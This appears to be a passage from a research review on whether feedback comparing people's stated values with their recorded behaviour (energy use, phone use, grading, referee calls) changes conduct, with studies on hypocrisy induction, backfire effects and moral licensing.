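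McLellan replied that Hollen's message was actually a form of self-confrontation. It told students that the general public ranked beauty low and that young, educated people ranked it higher, and he assumed that most of them saw themselves as caring about the environment. He may be right, but most persuasive messages appeal to something the audience already believes about itself. If every message that works counts as self-confrontation, no experiment could show that persuasion is enough without it.

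McLellan describes a failed attempt from 1971, in which a researcher named Waddell tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant. The students learned that those most committed to helping Black people ranked "a world at peace" near the bottom and "black value system" near the top, and the experimenter called the opposite ranking unrealistic. Their rankings differed from the control group's immediately afterward, but not three or six weeks later. The students evidently changed their rankings temporarily to suit the experimenter. An immediate change in rankings is therefore poor evidence that values have changed, while Rokeach's results at 15 months and later are harder to explain this way.

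The persistence is surprising, since *Dual Route to value change* describes values as central to people's sense of who they are and therefore less open to change than attitudes. Perhaps students changed their understanding of the word "equality" more than how much they cared about it. The word might have suggested equal incomes before the session and the right to vote afterward. Such a change could last for years, and could even lead someone to join the NAACP, without any deep reordering of values.

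### Other values, and what happens to their opposites

Nearly all of this work pushed people toward equality on an American campus around 1970, when many other influences were pushing them the same way. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, tried the method on a more personal goal, losing weight. They first found that people who had lost weight tended to value wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who had tried and failed. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to a self-confrontation session based on this finding, a group discussion, or no treatment.

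The self-confrontation group lost more weight over two months than the other two groups, and the difference lasted another year. This is stronger evidence than most of the earlier studies provide, because weight doesn't depend on what people think the researcher wants to hear, and the discussion group controls for some of the effect of getting attention. Changes in values during the first two months were consistent with people losing weight because wisdom had become more important to them relative to happiness. But they lost the weight over the same two months, so losing it might have changed their values instead. There were also only about 29 people per group.

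Raising one value can also lower others. This always happens in a ranking, where another value must move down to make room. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, so raising one should also raise its neighbors, lower its opposites and leave the rest unchanged. Gregory Maio and colleagues found this pattern in 2009, using a confrontation procedure like Rokeach's. In another experiment in the same paper, they subtly reminded some people of achievement and others of benevolence. Those reminded of achievement did better at puzzles and were less helpful to the experimenter, while those reminded of benevolence did worse at the puzzles and helped more.

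The puzzle result should be treated with caution, because experiments with subtle reminders have often failed to replicate, as the Ten Commandments experiment did. The change in values is more directly relevant. If feedback leads the parent with the phone log to care more about her evenings at home, she may also come to care less about getting ahead at work. She might be glad of that, but it goes beyond the help with her phone that she asked for.

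### Blaming a whole group for what a few people did

A more recent method is to confront people with a double standard instead of having them rank values. Many Americans hold Muslims in general partly responsible for attacks by Muslim extremists, but don't hold white people or Christians responsible for attacks by white or Christian extremists. In *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018) first tested eight videos meant to reduce anti-Muslim feeling. The most successful was an interview, about two minutes long, in which a Muslim American woman pointed out the double standard.

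They then turned the idea into an exercise. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they themselves and white Americans were for three mass killings by white men, including Dylann Roof's murder of nine Black churchgoers. Next they rated individual Muslims. For example, they rated how responsible a bank teller in Jordan named Ahmad was for the Brussels Airport attack. Finally, they answered the key question of how responsible Muslims in general were for the 2015 attacks in Paris.

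People who did the exercise gave an average answer of 18 to the last question, compared with 35 for people who went straight to it (*d* = 0.47). Those who did the exercise also signed fewer anti-Muslim petitions on balance, though this effect was smaller (*d* = 0.26). When the researchers repeated the exercise with new participants and slightly different questions, the averages were 12 and 34. Correcting people's overestimates of Muslim violence had no measurable effect on blame, and neither did reminding them that Americans had once opposed taking in Jewish refugees.

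The people in this exercise never saw a gap, so it isn't strictly gap feedback. They first said that they weren't to blame for Dylann Roof. When they were then asked how much they blamed Muslims, they could avoid inconsistency by giving a low answer. Bruneau and colleagues think this is a strength, and suspect that asking about Muslims first would make people defensive. Two of the less successful videos also implied hypocrisy, but more combatively. If the researchers are right, the order of the questions matters a lot, and an app that starts with the user's failure uses the wrong order.

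The effect may have causes other than a wish to avoid hypocrisy. After moving a slider close to zero half a dozen times, people may simply leave it there. The bank teller may also have reminded them that most Muslims are ordinary people with jobs. If either explanation is right, the effect would be short-lived, and the American experiments measured only the immediate effect.

*A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020), a preregistered follow-up in Spain, reports that the intervention reduced collective blame of Muslims and hostility towards them one month and one year later. The effects were strongest among people who strongly value consistency, which supports the hypocrisy explanation over explanations based on the slider or the bank teller.

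Summaries of the Spanish study differ on how long the effect lasted. Reynolds (2019), in *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*, reports average initial blame ratings of 16 with the exercise and 44 without, a significant difference after a month, and only a trend in that direction after a year. Berger (2019), in the university's press release, *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment*, writes that the difference remained steady for the whole year. For blame itself, the evidence is therefore solid at one month but weaker at a year. Between the first session and the one-month test, Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain, and people who had done the exercise blamed Muslims less for that attack too. This suggests that the exercise changed more than how people used a rating slider, though these outcomes are still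 survey answers.

The exercise also addresses only one kind of group blame. In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) distinguish blaming a whole group for what a few members did from blaming it for beliefs that one thinks most members hold. The second kind is common in hostility between political parties. Someone who thinks most members of a group hold terrible views isn't blaming the many for the few, so the exercise would reveal no double standard.

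### Ethics professors and ethics classes

If noticing contradictions in one's values were enough to improve conduct, ethics professors should behave noticeably well. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked professors in five American states about their moral views and behavior. About 60% of ethics professors said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the other philosophers (33%) and not much below professors in other fields (45%).

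Measures that don't rely on self-report give similar results. Ethicists were no more likely to vote than other professors, according to public records. Schwitzgebel also found that academic ethics books borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This doesn't show that studying ethics has no effect, because nobody assigned people at random to become ethicists. Perhaps people who worry about their own conduct go into ethics and would otherwise have behaved worse. But if a career of reflection has a large benefit, these comparisons don't reveal it.

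Teaching about a single ethical question had a clearer effect. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read and discussed one on charitable giving. Afterward, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

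The same team later found a similar drop in other classes, from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, this time compared with students who weren't taking the course. The receipts show a change in ordinary behavior without relying on students to remember or report what they bought. But they cover only campus purchases, mostly over a few weeks, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

Ethics professors and these students differ in many ways, but the contrast between them fits the rest of the evidence. The students spent a session on one practice and studied an argument for a specific change they could make at lunch. They also discussed it with classmates, some of whom were presumably changing their minds too. An ethicist can believe the same argument for twenty years while working with colleagues who also believe it but still eat meat. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about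 as good as those around them, which would also help explain why Rokeach's method had so little effect when it left out data on other students.

### How much of the contradiction came from the researchers

Ranking freedom first and equality eleventh isn't a contradiction. Someone who ranks 18 good things has to put most of them below the top, and a student who puts freedom first may well want it for everybody. She may think that equality mostly follows from freedom, or take "equality" to mean equal incomes. It was the experimenter who interpreted the ranking as selfish, meaning that students wanted freedom mainly for themselves. The second table made this interpretation more plausible because opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, but a pattern across groups can't show what any one student meant.

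McLellan's results suggest that this reading was essential. When students had to interpret the same tables themselves, their values didn't change significantly. His explanation is that people defend themselves against noticing a real inconsistency until someone spells it out. It is equally possible that most of the students reasonably saw no inconsistency.

According to Rokeach's theory, an experimenter can't create a contradiction, only bring out one that already exists between a student's values and her picture of herself as fair-minded. McLellan thought Waddell's attempt failed because it asked students to give up peace as a value for a self-image they may not have had. But McLellan also concedes that the research on value change had never measured anyone's self-image. Researchers assumed that nearly all their students saw themselves as egalitarian. That was probably true of most of them,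 but it means the contradictions depended on a self-image the researchers had assumed and on their interpretation of the students' values.

The weight-loss study depended even more on framing. Wanting to be thinner doesn't conflict with preferring happiness to wisdom, and the researchers chose that pair of values because it happened to distinguish successful dieters from unsuccessful ones. The method still seems to have worked, so people can respond to being told they have a contradiction even when the contradiction isn't real.

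In Bruneau's exercise, participants gave all the ratings themselves, on the same scale, and nobody told them what their answers meant. The researchers did choose the cases and, to make the comparison seem fair, pointed out that each white killer had acted out of his white identity. A participant who still thought the cases differed could object by giving a different answer, whereas Rokeach's students heard an interpretation of their answers before they could reply.

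The evidence that confrontation can have lasting effects is therefore also evidence that the confronter, whether an experimenter or an AI system, influences which value a person puts first. Suppose the parent's app tells her that mothers who use their phones in the evening care more about their own amusement than about their children. This message might work better than a plain chart of her minutes, especially if it included figures for other mothers, but it would make a claim about her motives that her phone log can't support.

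## Does feedback from records of actual behavior work better?

Feedback from records changes behavior on average, but the results vary a lot, and most experiments compare the record with a target or with other people's behavior instead of with a value the person holds. There are still good reasons to expect records to work better than Rokeach's feedback. His students could reasonably doubt that their rankings of 18 abstract words meant much, but it is harder to dispute an electricity meter reading. Records can also show people their behavior every day instead of once in a laboratory.

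### How feedback is supposed to work

The usual explanation of why feedback changes behavior comes from control theory, which psychologists borrowed from engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a standard, such as 20 degrees, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Then it measures again. For the parent with the phone log, the standard might be half an hour of phone use each evening. The log provides the measurement, the Sunday chart shows the comparison, and leaving the phone in the kitchen drawer is her response.

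The loop can fail at any of these points. The standard may be too vague for a phone to check, and the measurement can be misleading, as when the log counts a call to a sick sister. A chart that arrives on Sunday is too late to change what the parent did on Tuesday evening. The parent may also see the gap but not know what to do about it.

People can close the gap between their values and their behavior by lowering their standards instead of changing what they do. Accurate feedback can also reassure people who thought they were doing worse than they were. If the parent guesses that she spends four hours a night on her phone and learns that it's three, she has less reason to cut down.

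### What the large reviews found

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes, covering 23,663 observations, from studies in which people received feedback on how well they were doing at a task. Feedback improved performance by *d* = 0.41 on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases (38%, according to the textbook *Performance Management*). Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance couldn't explain this pattern, even though small studies produce some negative results by chance. In a later summary, they add that they found no difference, on average, between telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded, so learning that you have fallen short doesn't seem harmful in itself.

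Kluger and DeNisi's own explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to. They say it works best on a familiar task, when it helps people learn and draws attention to the gap between their performance and a goal. They expect it to work less well when it makes people think about themselves.

That is a problem for gap feedback, which almost has to make people think about themselves. A chart of minutes spent on the phone is about the phone, but a sentence about being present for her children makes the parent think about what kind of mother she is. Aronson expected such thoughts to make people change, whereas Kluger and DeNisi's theory implies that they hinder change. Both could be right about different kinds of behavior, since worrying about oneself probably interferes more with taking an exam than with turning off a tap. Kluger and DeNisi reviewed performance on tasks, where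 skill limits what people can achieve and someone else often sets the standard, so their average may not apply to private conduct.

Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, reviewed a more similar kind of feedback. They pooled 138 experiments, with 19,951 participants, that randomly assigned some people to a program encouraging them to monitor their progress toward a goal. The programs had a very large effect on monitoring (*d* = 1.98) and a moderate effect on goal attainment (*d* = 0.40, 95% CI 0.32 to 0.48). In the made-up example of parents' phone use, an effect of 0.40 would be 24 minutes a night.

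The increase in monitoring statistically accounted for at least part of the progress, which is consistent with monitoring having caused it. The programs also worked better when people physically recorded their results, and when they reported them to someone or made them public. But these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. If publicity does help, some of the benefit of monitoring comes from other people's expectations, much as the norm account of hypocrisy induction would predict.

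### Three kinds of information in one message

The parent's app could tell her that she used her phone for 190 minutes last night. It could add that this is more than most parents, or that she once wrote that these evenings matter to her. Only the reminder of what she wrote makes the message gap feedback, because it compares her behavior with her own value. Many tools mix these kinds of information. For example, the home energy reports that utilities send show a household its past use next to its neighbors' use and add tips on saving. *Overcoming Salience Bias* (Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues, 2018) puts the resulting savings at roughly 2% of electricity, but that figure can't show which part of the report produced them.

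To isolate the effect of a person's own value, an experiment needs two groups that see the same record and the same comparison with others, only one of which is also reminded of that value. Such experiments are rare, and the clearest one is more than forty years old.

### A letter about electricity and duty

Kantola, Syme and Campbell (1984), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation*, interviewed 272 people in Perth, Western Australia, whose homes had ducted air conditioning. Of these, 97% agreed or strongly agreed that it was each person's duty as a responsible citizen to save as much electricity as possible. The researchers then chose 203 who agreed but whose households used more energy than the average Perth household of the same size.

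After two weeks of meter readings, the researchers put one of four letters in each household's mailbox. The first only thanked people for the interview. The second added a pamphlet of tips on saving electricity, and the third also told the household that it was a high consumer. The fourth added a reminder that the person had said it was their duty to save electricity. The last two letters differed only in this reminder, since both compared the household with others by calling it a high consumer.

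| What the letter contained | Households | Electricity used, first two weeks | Electricity used, next two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks only | 25 | 297 kWh | 432 kWh |
| Tips | 30 | 285 kWh | 382 kWh |
| Tips and "high consumer" | 32 | 289 kWh | 416 kWh |
| Tips, "high consumer" and reminder of duty | 31 | 256 kWh | 383 kWh |

In the first two weeks, households that received the reminder used 33 kilowatt-hours (11%) less than those that were only told they were high consumers. Telling people that they used a lot seems to have added nothing beyond the tips. The reminder's effect is the best direct evidence that comparing people's behavior with their own stated value can do more than information alone. The reminder was only a few lines in a letter to one member of the household.

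This evidence is still weak. Kantola and colleagues write in their summary that the reminded households used less than every other group in those two weeks, but in the results section they report statistical significance only for the comparison with the thank-you letter. If the standard errors in the paper apply to each group's average, a difference of 33 kilowatt-hours would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The final analysis also covers only 118 of the 203 households, because the researchers dropped those with long absences or visitors and those they couldn't reach again. Kantola and colleagues also acknowledge that no group was reminded of its duty without being told about its high consumption. The reminder might therefore have worked even if households hadn't been shown a gap between their values and their behavior.

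The researchers interviewed people again after the last meter reading. Of those who had received the reminder, 61% strongly agreed that they had a duty to save electricity, compared with 76% to 87% in the other groups. The groups had given similar answers at the start. This difference could also be chance (*p* = 0.07), but it fits the idea that some people used less electricity and others decided that saving it mattered less.

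The experiment also shows why meter readings matter. Among people who had heard only that they were high consumers, 65% said they had tried to cut down, close to the 69% in the group that received the reminder, but these people's meters showed no significant saving. If a researcher had counted only the postcards people sent back to ask for more tips, the reminder would have seemed to backfire, because 23% of the "high consumer" group sent one and nobody who received the reminder did.

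### Feedback during a shower

Tiefenbeck and colleagues tested faster feedback with 697 Swiss households of one or two people. Each household attached a meter to its shower hose. For the first ten showers, every meter showed only the water temperature. After that, two of the three groups could also see how much water and energy they were using as they showered, along with an efficiency grade from A to G and a polar bear on a shrinking ice floe. The control group still saw only the temperature.

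Water and energy use per shower fell by 22% compared with the control group. The drop began with the first shower with feedback and lasted for the two months of the study. The difference among Dickerson's swimmers was similar, at 27%, but it was based on one shower each, while the Swiss meters recorded about 70 per household. One of the two feedback groups could also see how much water the previous shower had used, which made no further difference.

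Timing seems to matter a great deal. The Swiss households had earlier taken part in a study that gave them feedback on their total electricity use, and people in that study saved an average of 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day. With the shower display, the saving was 1.2. Someone who sees the number climbing can turn the water off, whereas someone who sees a monthly total has to work out what caused it and remember to act later. (A shower is also an unusually favorable case, because stopping takes one movement and the person is already standing at the tap.)

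A related experiment suggests that people who know about a problem may still need to notice it at the right moment to act on it. Fang, Goette and colleagues (2020) gave some households reports on the energy they used for showering, some a live display, and some both. Over three months, the reports alone taught people more about their energy use but didn't reduce it. The live display did reduce it, and adding the reports increased the savings by more than half.

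None of this evidence isolates the effect of comparing people's behavior with their own stated values. Tiefenbeck and colleagues didn't show participants figures for other households, so social comparison can't explain much of their result. But the display's grade of F and stranded polar bear suggest a standard even to someone who never stated one. People in the top fifth for strength of environmental attitudes saved 0.75 kilowatt-hours per shower, compared with 0.5 in the bottom fifth. So caring about the environment may have added to the effect, but the people who cared least still saved two-thirds as much as those who cared most.

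The participants had volunteered for a study about energy efficiency, so they may have been more responsive than other people. But they reported weaker environmental attitudes than the general Swiss population.

### Phones, with and without limits

The parent's app would be one of many. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2020) reviewed about 40 tools that researchers had built to help people control their use of technology. Twenty-two displayed usage data, but only eight let users compare their behavior with goals they had set, which were mostly amounts of time.

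Showing people their screen time doesn't seem to reduce it by itself. Zimmermann (2021), in *Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track*, reports from a field study of 242 people that tracking made them more aware of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023), in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, randomly assigned 112 students to track their use, to track it and set time limits, or to track it with the screen in grayscale. A 2021 conference version of the paper reports that students who only tracked their use didn't lower it. Time limits reduced use modestly and gradually. Grayscale reduced it immediately and by a larger amount, although it only made the phone duller to look at and gave students no information about their behavior.

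Everyone in that trial tracked their phone use, so the students who did nothing else might have used their phones even more without tracking. But a large benefit from tracking alone seems unlikely. One possible reason, based on control theory, is that the students had a measurement but the researchers hadn't asked them to set a standard to compare it with.

Other trials also give people a standard to compare their behavior with. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) describes a three-week trial that split 70 iPhone users evenly between an app and a control group. The app showed people a full-screen reminder whenever they passed a time limit they had set for themselves, and let them quit or carry on. People with the app reported spending about 29 minutes less per day on their most problematic app (95% confidence interval 16 to 43).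 Their scores for problematic social media use didn't change significantly. The interruption may have reduced use as much as the comparison with their own limit did, because it gave them an easy moment to stop.

Limits are also easy to ignore. In a one-week trial with 17 people, *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025) found no significant benefit from limits over tracking alone, though a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. About half of the people with limits said they had overridden them around half the time, which shows that a person can see the gap and still keep scrolling.

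Who sets the standard also matters. In *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage*, Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma (2026) ran a twelve-week trial with 149 people. One group chose a goal of cutting phone use by 10%, 20% or 30%, another received a goal of 14%, and a control group had no goal. Phones logged everyone's use automatically. According to ScienceAlert, people who chose their goals cut their use by an average of 49 minutes a day and those with assigned goals by 23 minutes, while the control group's use rose by 11 minutes.

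Both groups with goals earned a small payment for each day they succeeded, so comparing them with the control group can't separate the effect of goals from the effect of money. The comparison between chosen and assigned goals is cleaner, because the payments and the average size of the goals were the same. It suggests that people work harder toward goals they choose themselves. However, choosing a percentage from a menu isn't the same as stating a value, and nobody asked the participants why they wanted to use their phones less or what they hoped to do with the time.

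Comparison with other people can also reduce phone use. In an experiment with college students, Bhattacharyya found that many were wrong about how their screen time ranked among their peers, and that correcting them lowered average use. If an app showed the parent both her own words and other parents' screen time, the comparison alone might account for any drop in her phone use.

### Teachers and their stereotypes

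Meters and logs can measure electricity and time, but many values concern how people treat each other. In *Revealing Stereotypes* (2024), Alesina, Carlana and colleagues studied middle school teachers in Italy. Teachers there give immigrant students lower grades than Italian students with the same scores on blindly graded tests. The teachers in the study took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort names and adjectives on a screen. A teacher who sorts more slowly when immigrant names and words like "smart" go on the same side of the screen gets a score indicating a negative stereotype.

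The main experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 schools. The researchers offered to email teachers their scores, and more than 80% accepted. In half the schools, chosen at random, the emails arrived shortly before end-of-semester grading, and in the other half shortly after. Teachers didn't know that the researchers could see the grades they gave, which makes it less likely that they graded to please the researchers.

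On a scale from 3 to 10, the gap between Italian and immigrant students' grades was 0.35 points smaller in schools where teachers could see their own scores before grading. Immigrant students' grades were 0.2 points higher, and Italian students' grades were 0.15 points lower. Immigrant students were also about 6 percentage points less likely to fail. This is some of the strongest evidence that private feedback about oneself can change conduct, because the grades were real decisions by working teachers.

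It is less clear whether the new grades were fairer. At the end of the school year, when teachers are more reluctant to fail anyone, the gap between immigrant students and others with the same test scores was only about 0.1 points. Alesina and colleagues estimate that the feedback's effect on end-of-year grades would be about 0.23 points, which is larger than that gap. The two figures come from different analyses, so the comparison is rough, but some teachers may have overcorrected. In their VoxEU column *Revealing implicit stereotypes*, the researchers accept that the feedback could lead teachers to favor immigrant students if stereotypes hadn't been affecting the teachers' grading.

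The teachers' test scores are also a poor substitute for records of their behavior. They measure reaction times instead of grading, and they are noisy. Each teacher took one version with boys' names and one with girls' names, and the two scores correlated at only 0.28. An email listing the grades a teacher gave to students with equal test scores would come closer to showing a gap in how the teacher treated them.

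A second experiment tested whether teachers needed to know their own scores. The researchers sent 179 other teachers a general message about bias against immigrants and added the personal score for about half of them. Roughly three weeks later, the teachers graded ten short tests, on which the researchers had randomly placed Italian or immigrant names. On average, adding the personal score didn't change the gap between grades for Italian and immigrant names. But teachers with strong stereotypes, who didn't respond to the general message alone, gave tests with immigrant names relatively better grades if they had also received their scores. This effect came mainly from teachers who had expected a better score.

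These subgroup results come from a small experiment, so they need to be replicated. If they hold up, they suggest that personal feedback most helps people who have a problem and don't know it. Telling the parent that she uses her phone for three hours a night would then do little if she already suspected it.

The teachers' values may also have mattered. In the main experiment, teachers who had said that immigrants and natives should have equal access to jobs responded more strongly to their scores, as one would expect if the scores worked by revealing a conflict with a value. But the emails didn't mention what teachers had said about jobs, and the researchers couldn't assign teachers to hold egalitarian views. The researchers suggest that teachers with these views may simply have been more surprised.

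### Publicity about referees

Professional basketball provides a much longer record of decisions. In May 2007, newspapers and television networks widely reported a study by Price and Wolfers showing that National Basketball Association referees called more fouls on players of a different race from their own. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) checked what happened after the coverage.

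Between 1991 and 2002, players received 0.18 more fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a full game, when all the referees were of the other race instead of their own. That was about 4% of the average. The difference was 0.23 fouls in the four seasons before the publicity and almost exactly zero in the four seasons after it.

The evidence that publicity caused the drop is suggestive but not strong, because there was no comparison group of referees who hadn't heard the news, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of almost half a foul to a very slight rise. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Most of the regular referees stayed on, and those who left had been no more biased than the rest. The share of games with mixed-race crews changed little. League officials said they hadn't discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives.

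As far as we know, nobody showed individual referees their own figures. They learned about a bias in their profession, along with millions of basketball fans, so they may have changed because they wanted to be fair or because they wanted to avoid public criticism. Pope and colleagues say it is an open question whether telling referees privately would have had the same effect. The Italian experiments suggest that private feedback can work for teachers, but teachers can reconsider a grade before submitting it, while a referee has a fraction of a second to call a foul.

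### What happens when the feedback stops

Feedback might help people form a habit that continues without it, or it might work only while they can see it. The shower experiment doesn't show which happened, because the display stayed on until the end. The effect didn't weaken over two months, so people didn't get used to the numbers and start ignoring them. But they might have returned to longer showers as soon as they removed the meter.

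Sachdeva's phone trial continued for 28 days after the payments ended. ScienceAlert reports that people who had chosen their own goals were then using their phones 16 minutes a day less than before the trial, people with assigned goals 11 minutes less, and the control group 2 minutes more. Compared with the control group, the reduction had shrunk from 60 minutes to 18 for people with chosen goals, and from 34 to 13 for those with assigned goals. About a third of the effect therefore remained in the month after the payments ended. Because the rest disappeared when people stopped being paid, the trial doesn't show what would happen if they lost only the feedback.

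The electricity letter is a purer test, because each household received it once, but the experiment was too small to show whether the effect faded, or even to be sure that there was one. Kantola and colleagues concluded that it faded after two weeks, because by then the reminded households were using no less electricity than those that had received only tips. But the difference between the two groups of "high consumers", which isolates the reminder of duty, was 33 kilowatt-hours in both periods. The weather was also hotter in the second period, and everyone used more electricity.

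The longest follow-up of private feedback on bias is the three weeks between the teachers' emails and the online grading task. In the main experiment, the control schools received their scores within two weeks of grading, so the researchers had no untreated group for later comparisons. On average, the referees' bias did not return over four seasons, which is far longer than any effect lasted in the other experiments. But referees work in front of television cameras, and after 2007 they had good reason to think that someone was still counting the fouls they called.

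## When does such feedback backfire, and what prevents it?

Feedback on the gap between people's values and their behavior can make them behave worse. In *The Hypocrisy Trap*, the behavioral scientist Michael Hallsworth (2025) describes an experiment with shoppers in Paris. Some signed a poster against plastic bags, while others signed it and then recalled times they had used plastic bags. The second group took more plastic bags at the checkout.

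More often, people feel uncomfortable and relieve the discomfort without changing their behavior. Jeff Stone, who helped develop hypocrisy induction, told Medical Xpress (2008) that psychologists have long known that discomfort leads people to decide what they did wasn't so bad. This seems to happen more when other people are watching, and less when people can do something about the lapse right away.

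### Lowering the value or excusing the lapse

In 1998 Carrie Fried published two studies in which people argued for recycling and then recalled times when they hadn't recycled. When she identified participants personally with their lapses, the procedure had no significant effect on their behavior. This may be because, as she found in the second study, these participants felt uncomfortable but came to think that recycling was less important instead of doing more of it.

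Fried hadn't expected this, because on Aronson's theory, tying the lapses more closely to the person should, if anything, increase the pressure to change. One guess is that people who know someone else has a list of their failures feel unable to undo them, but can still decide that the cause never mattered much. The result needs replicating. If it holds up, it is a problem for feedback based on records, because a phone log or an electricity bill is always tied to a person or household.

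Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, directly examined whether people made excuses. Their analysis covers 222 online participants, who all read a text about carbon emissions that stressed individual responsibility. One group then rated how often in the past month they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things. A second group rated how often they had done them, and a control group rated nothing.

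The people who rated their failures felt worse than the control group and agreed more with the excuse that changing their lifestyle was unnecessary (a difference of about *d* = 0.57). But their intentions to change were identical to the control group's, at 5.39 out of 7. With about 74 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. It also had people read about the standard instead of advocating it, and weak first steps like this seem to do little in other hypocrisy experiments.

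Asking people to justify their lapses can also keep the feedback from working. In *Justifying our own counter-normative behaviors as a route for hypocrisy reduction?*, participants argued for protecting the environment and then either described or justified things they had done that harmed it. Only those who described their lapses became more willing to volunteer. In a second study, people who justified their lapses felt less discomfort and anxiety than people who described them, which suggests that justifying the lapses had already relieved those feelings.

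An app that asks the parent why she went over her limit may therefore invite an excuse. Asking what she was doing at eight o'clock would be safer, though it would miss good reasons, such as a manager who insists on an answer. Hallsworth adds that the lapse should be recent, so people can't say they have since changed, and should concern exactly the behavior they advocated. Records of behavior meet both conditions better than memory does.

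### Making up for it with another good deed

People can also repair their self-image without changing the behavior that damaged it. In 1997 Stone and colleagues put students through hypocrisy induction about condom use, then gave some of them only the chance to donate to a homeless shelter, and most did. When other students could either donate or buy condoms, about three quarters bought condoms and only about one in eight donated.

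The result is encouraging because most people preferred to fix the actual problem when they could. But other hypocrisy experiments often measure whether people volunteer for a cause, so some of what researchers count as success may be people making amends elsewhere. For example, the French students who had recalled discriminating offered more time to an antidiscrimination association but didn't clearly treat the Black player better.

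Psychologists call this moral compensation, which means behaving better after doing something wrong. The opposite, moral licensing, is behaving worse after doing something good. Licensing could undermine positive feedback. If the parent hears that she kept her phone sessions short all week, she might feel entitled to a long one. Licensing could also undermine the advocacy step if recording a video for new parents makes her feel that she has done her part.

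Researchers disagree about how common licensing is. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a small to medium effect. But in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and other colleagues had already reported three studies that did not find the effect, the largest with 940 people.

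Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for missing null results in two ways. In the first, they checked whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, then estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. In the second, they estimated how much less likely researchers are to publish nonsignificant results and adjusted the average effect accordingly. The two estimates differed, and Kuper and Bott think the first may be too low and the second too high.

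To explain the conflicting results, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. Someone answering an experimenter face to face counted as observed, and someone alone at a computer as unobserved.

| Analysis of moral licensing | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
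|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* | 0.31 | not given |
| Kuper and Bott | 0.27 | -0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | 0.13 | -0.01 |

(The last two rows use Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.)

If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is mostly about reputation, and people relax after a good deed only when others have seen it. The parent could then look at a good chart alone without much risk, but might slacken after posting it to a group of other parents. However, the experiments weren't randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, and many of the unobserved ones took place online, so other differences between laboratory and online studies could explain part of the result.

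*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) also included experiments whose designers had expected good deeds to lead to more good deeds. It found reliable licensing only when the outcome was bad behavior, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25). Agreeing to a small request for help made people more helpful when they then received a larger one (*g* = 0.44).

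Ferguson and colleagues' analysis of what people do after behaving badly is more relevant to gap feedback. Across 132 effects, people who had done something wrong, or recalled or imagined it, reliably went on to do more good (*g* = 0.27), but they didn't reliably do less harm. That fits the behavior of the students who donated to the shelter. The figure may be too high if publication bias affects compensation as it seems to affect licensing. More reassuringly, the analysis found no reliable sign that bad behavior leads to more bad behavior, so reminding people of their lapses doesn't seem to make them give up on being good.

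In the study by Bosone and colleagues, people who rated how often they had acted in environmentally friendly ways agreed more strongly than the control group that they had already done enough. Their intentions were also somewhat lower, at 4.91, but that difference could be due to chance.

In a field study published in 2013 by Verena Tiefenbeck and others, households in an American apartment complex used about 6% less water when they received weekly feedback on it, but about 6% more electricity than households without the feedback. The meter readings can't show why, but people may have felt that they had done their share for the environment, or may simply have paid less attention to their electricity use. The researchers noticed the increase only because they also measured electricity, which the feedback didn't cover.

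### Finding that everyone else does it too

People feel less uncomfortable about acting against their values when others in their group do the same. McKimmie, Terry and colleagues (2003), in *I'm a hypocrite, but so is everyone else*, made people feel hypocritical and varied whether other members of their group appeared to behave the same way. People changed their attitudes most, and identified less with the group, when they were thinking of themselves as group members and the others did not appear to share their behavior. The researchers concluded that these people felt the most discomfort.

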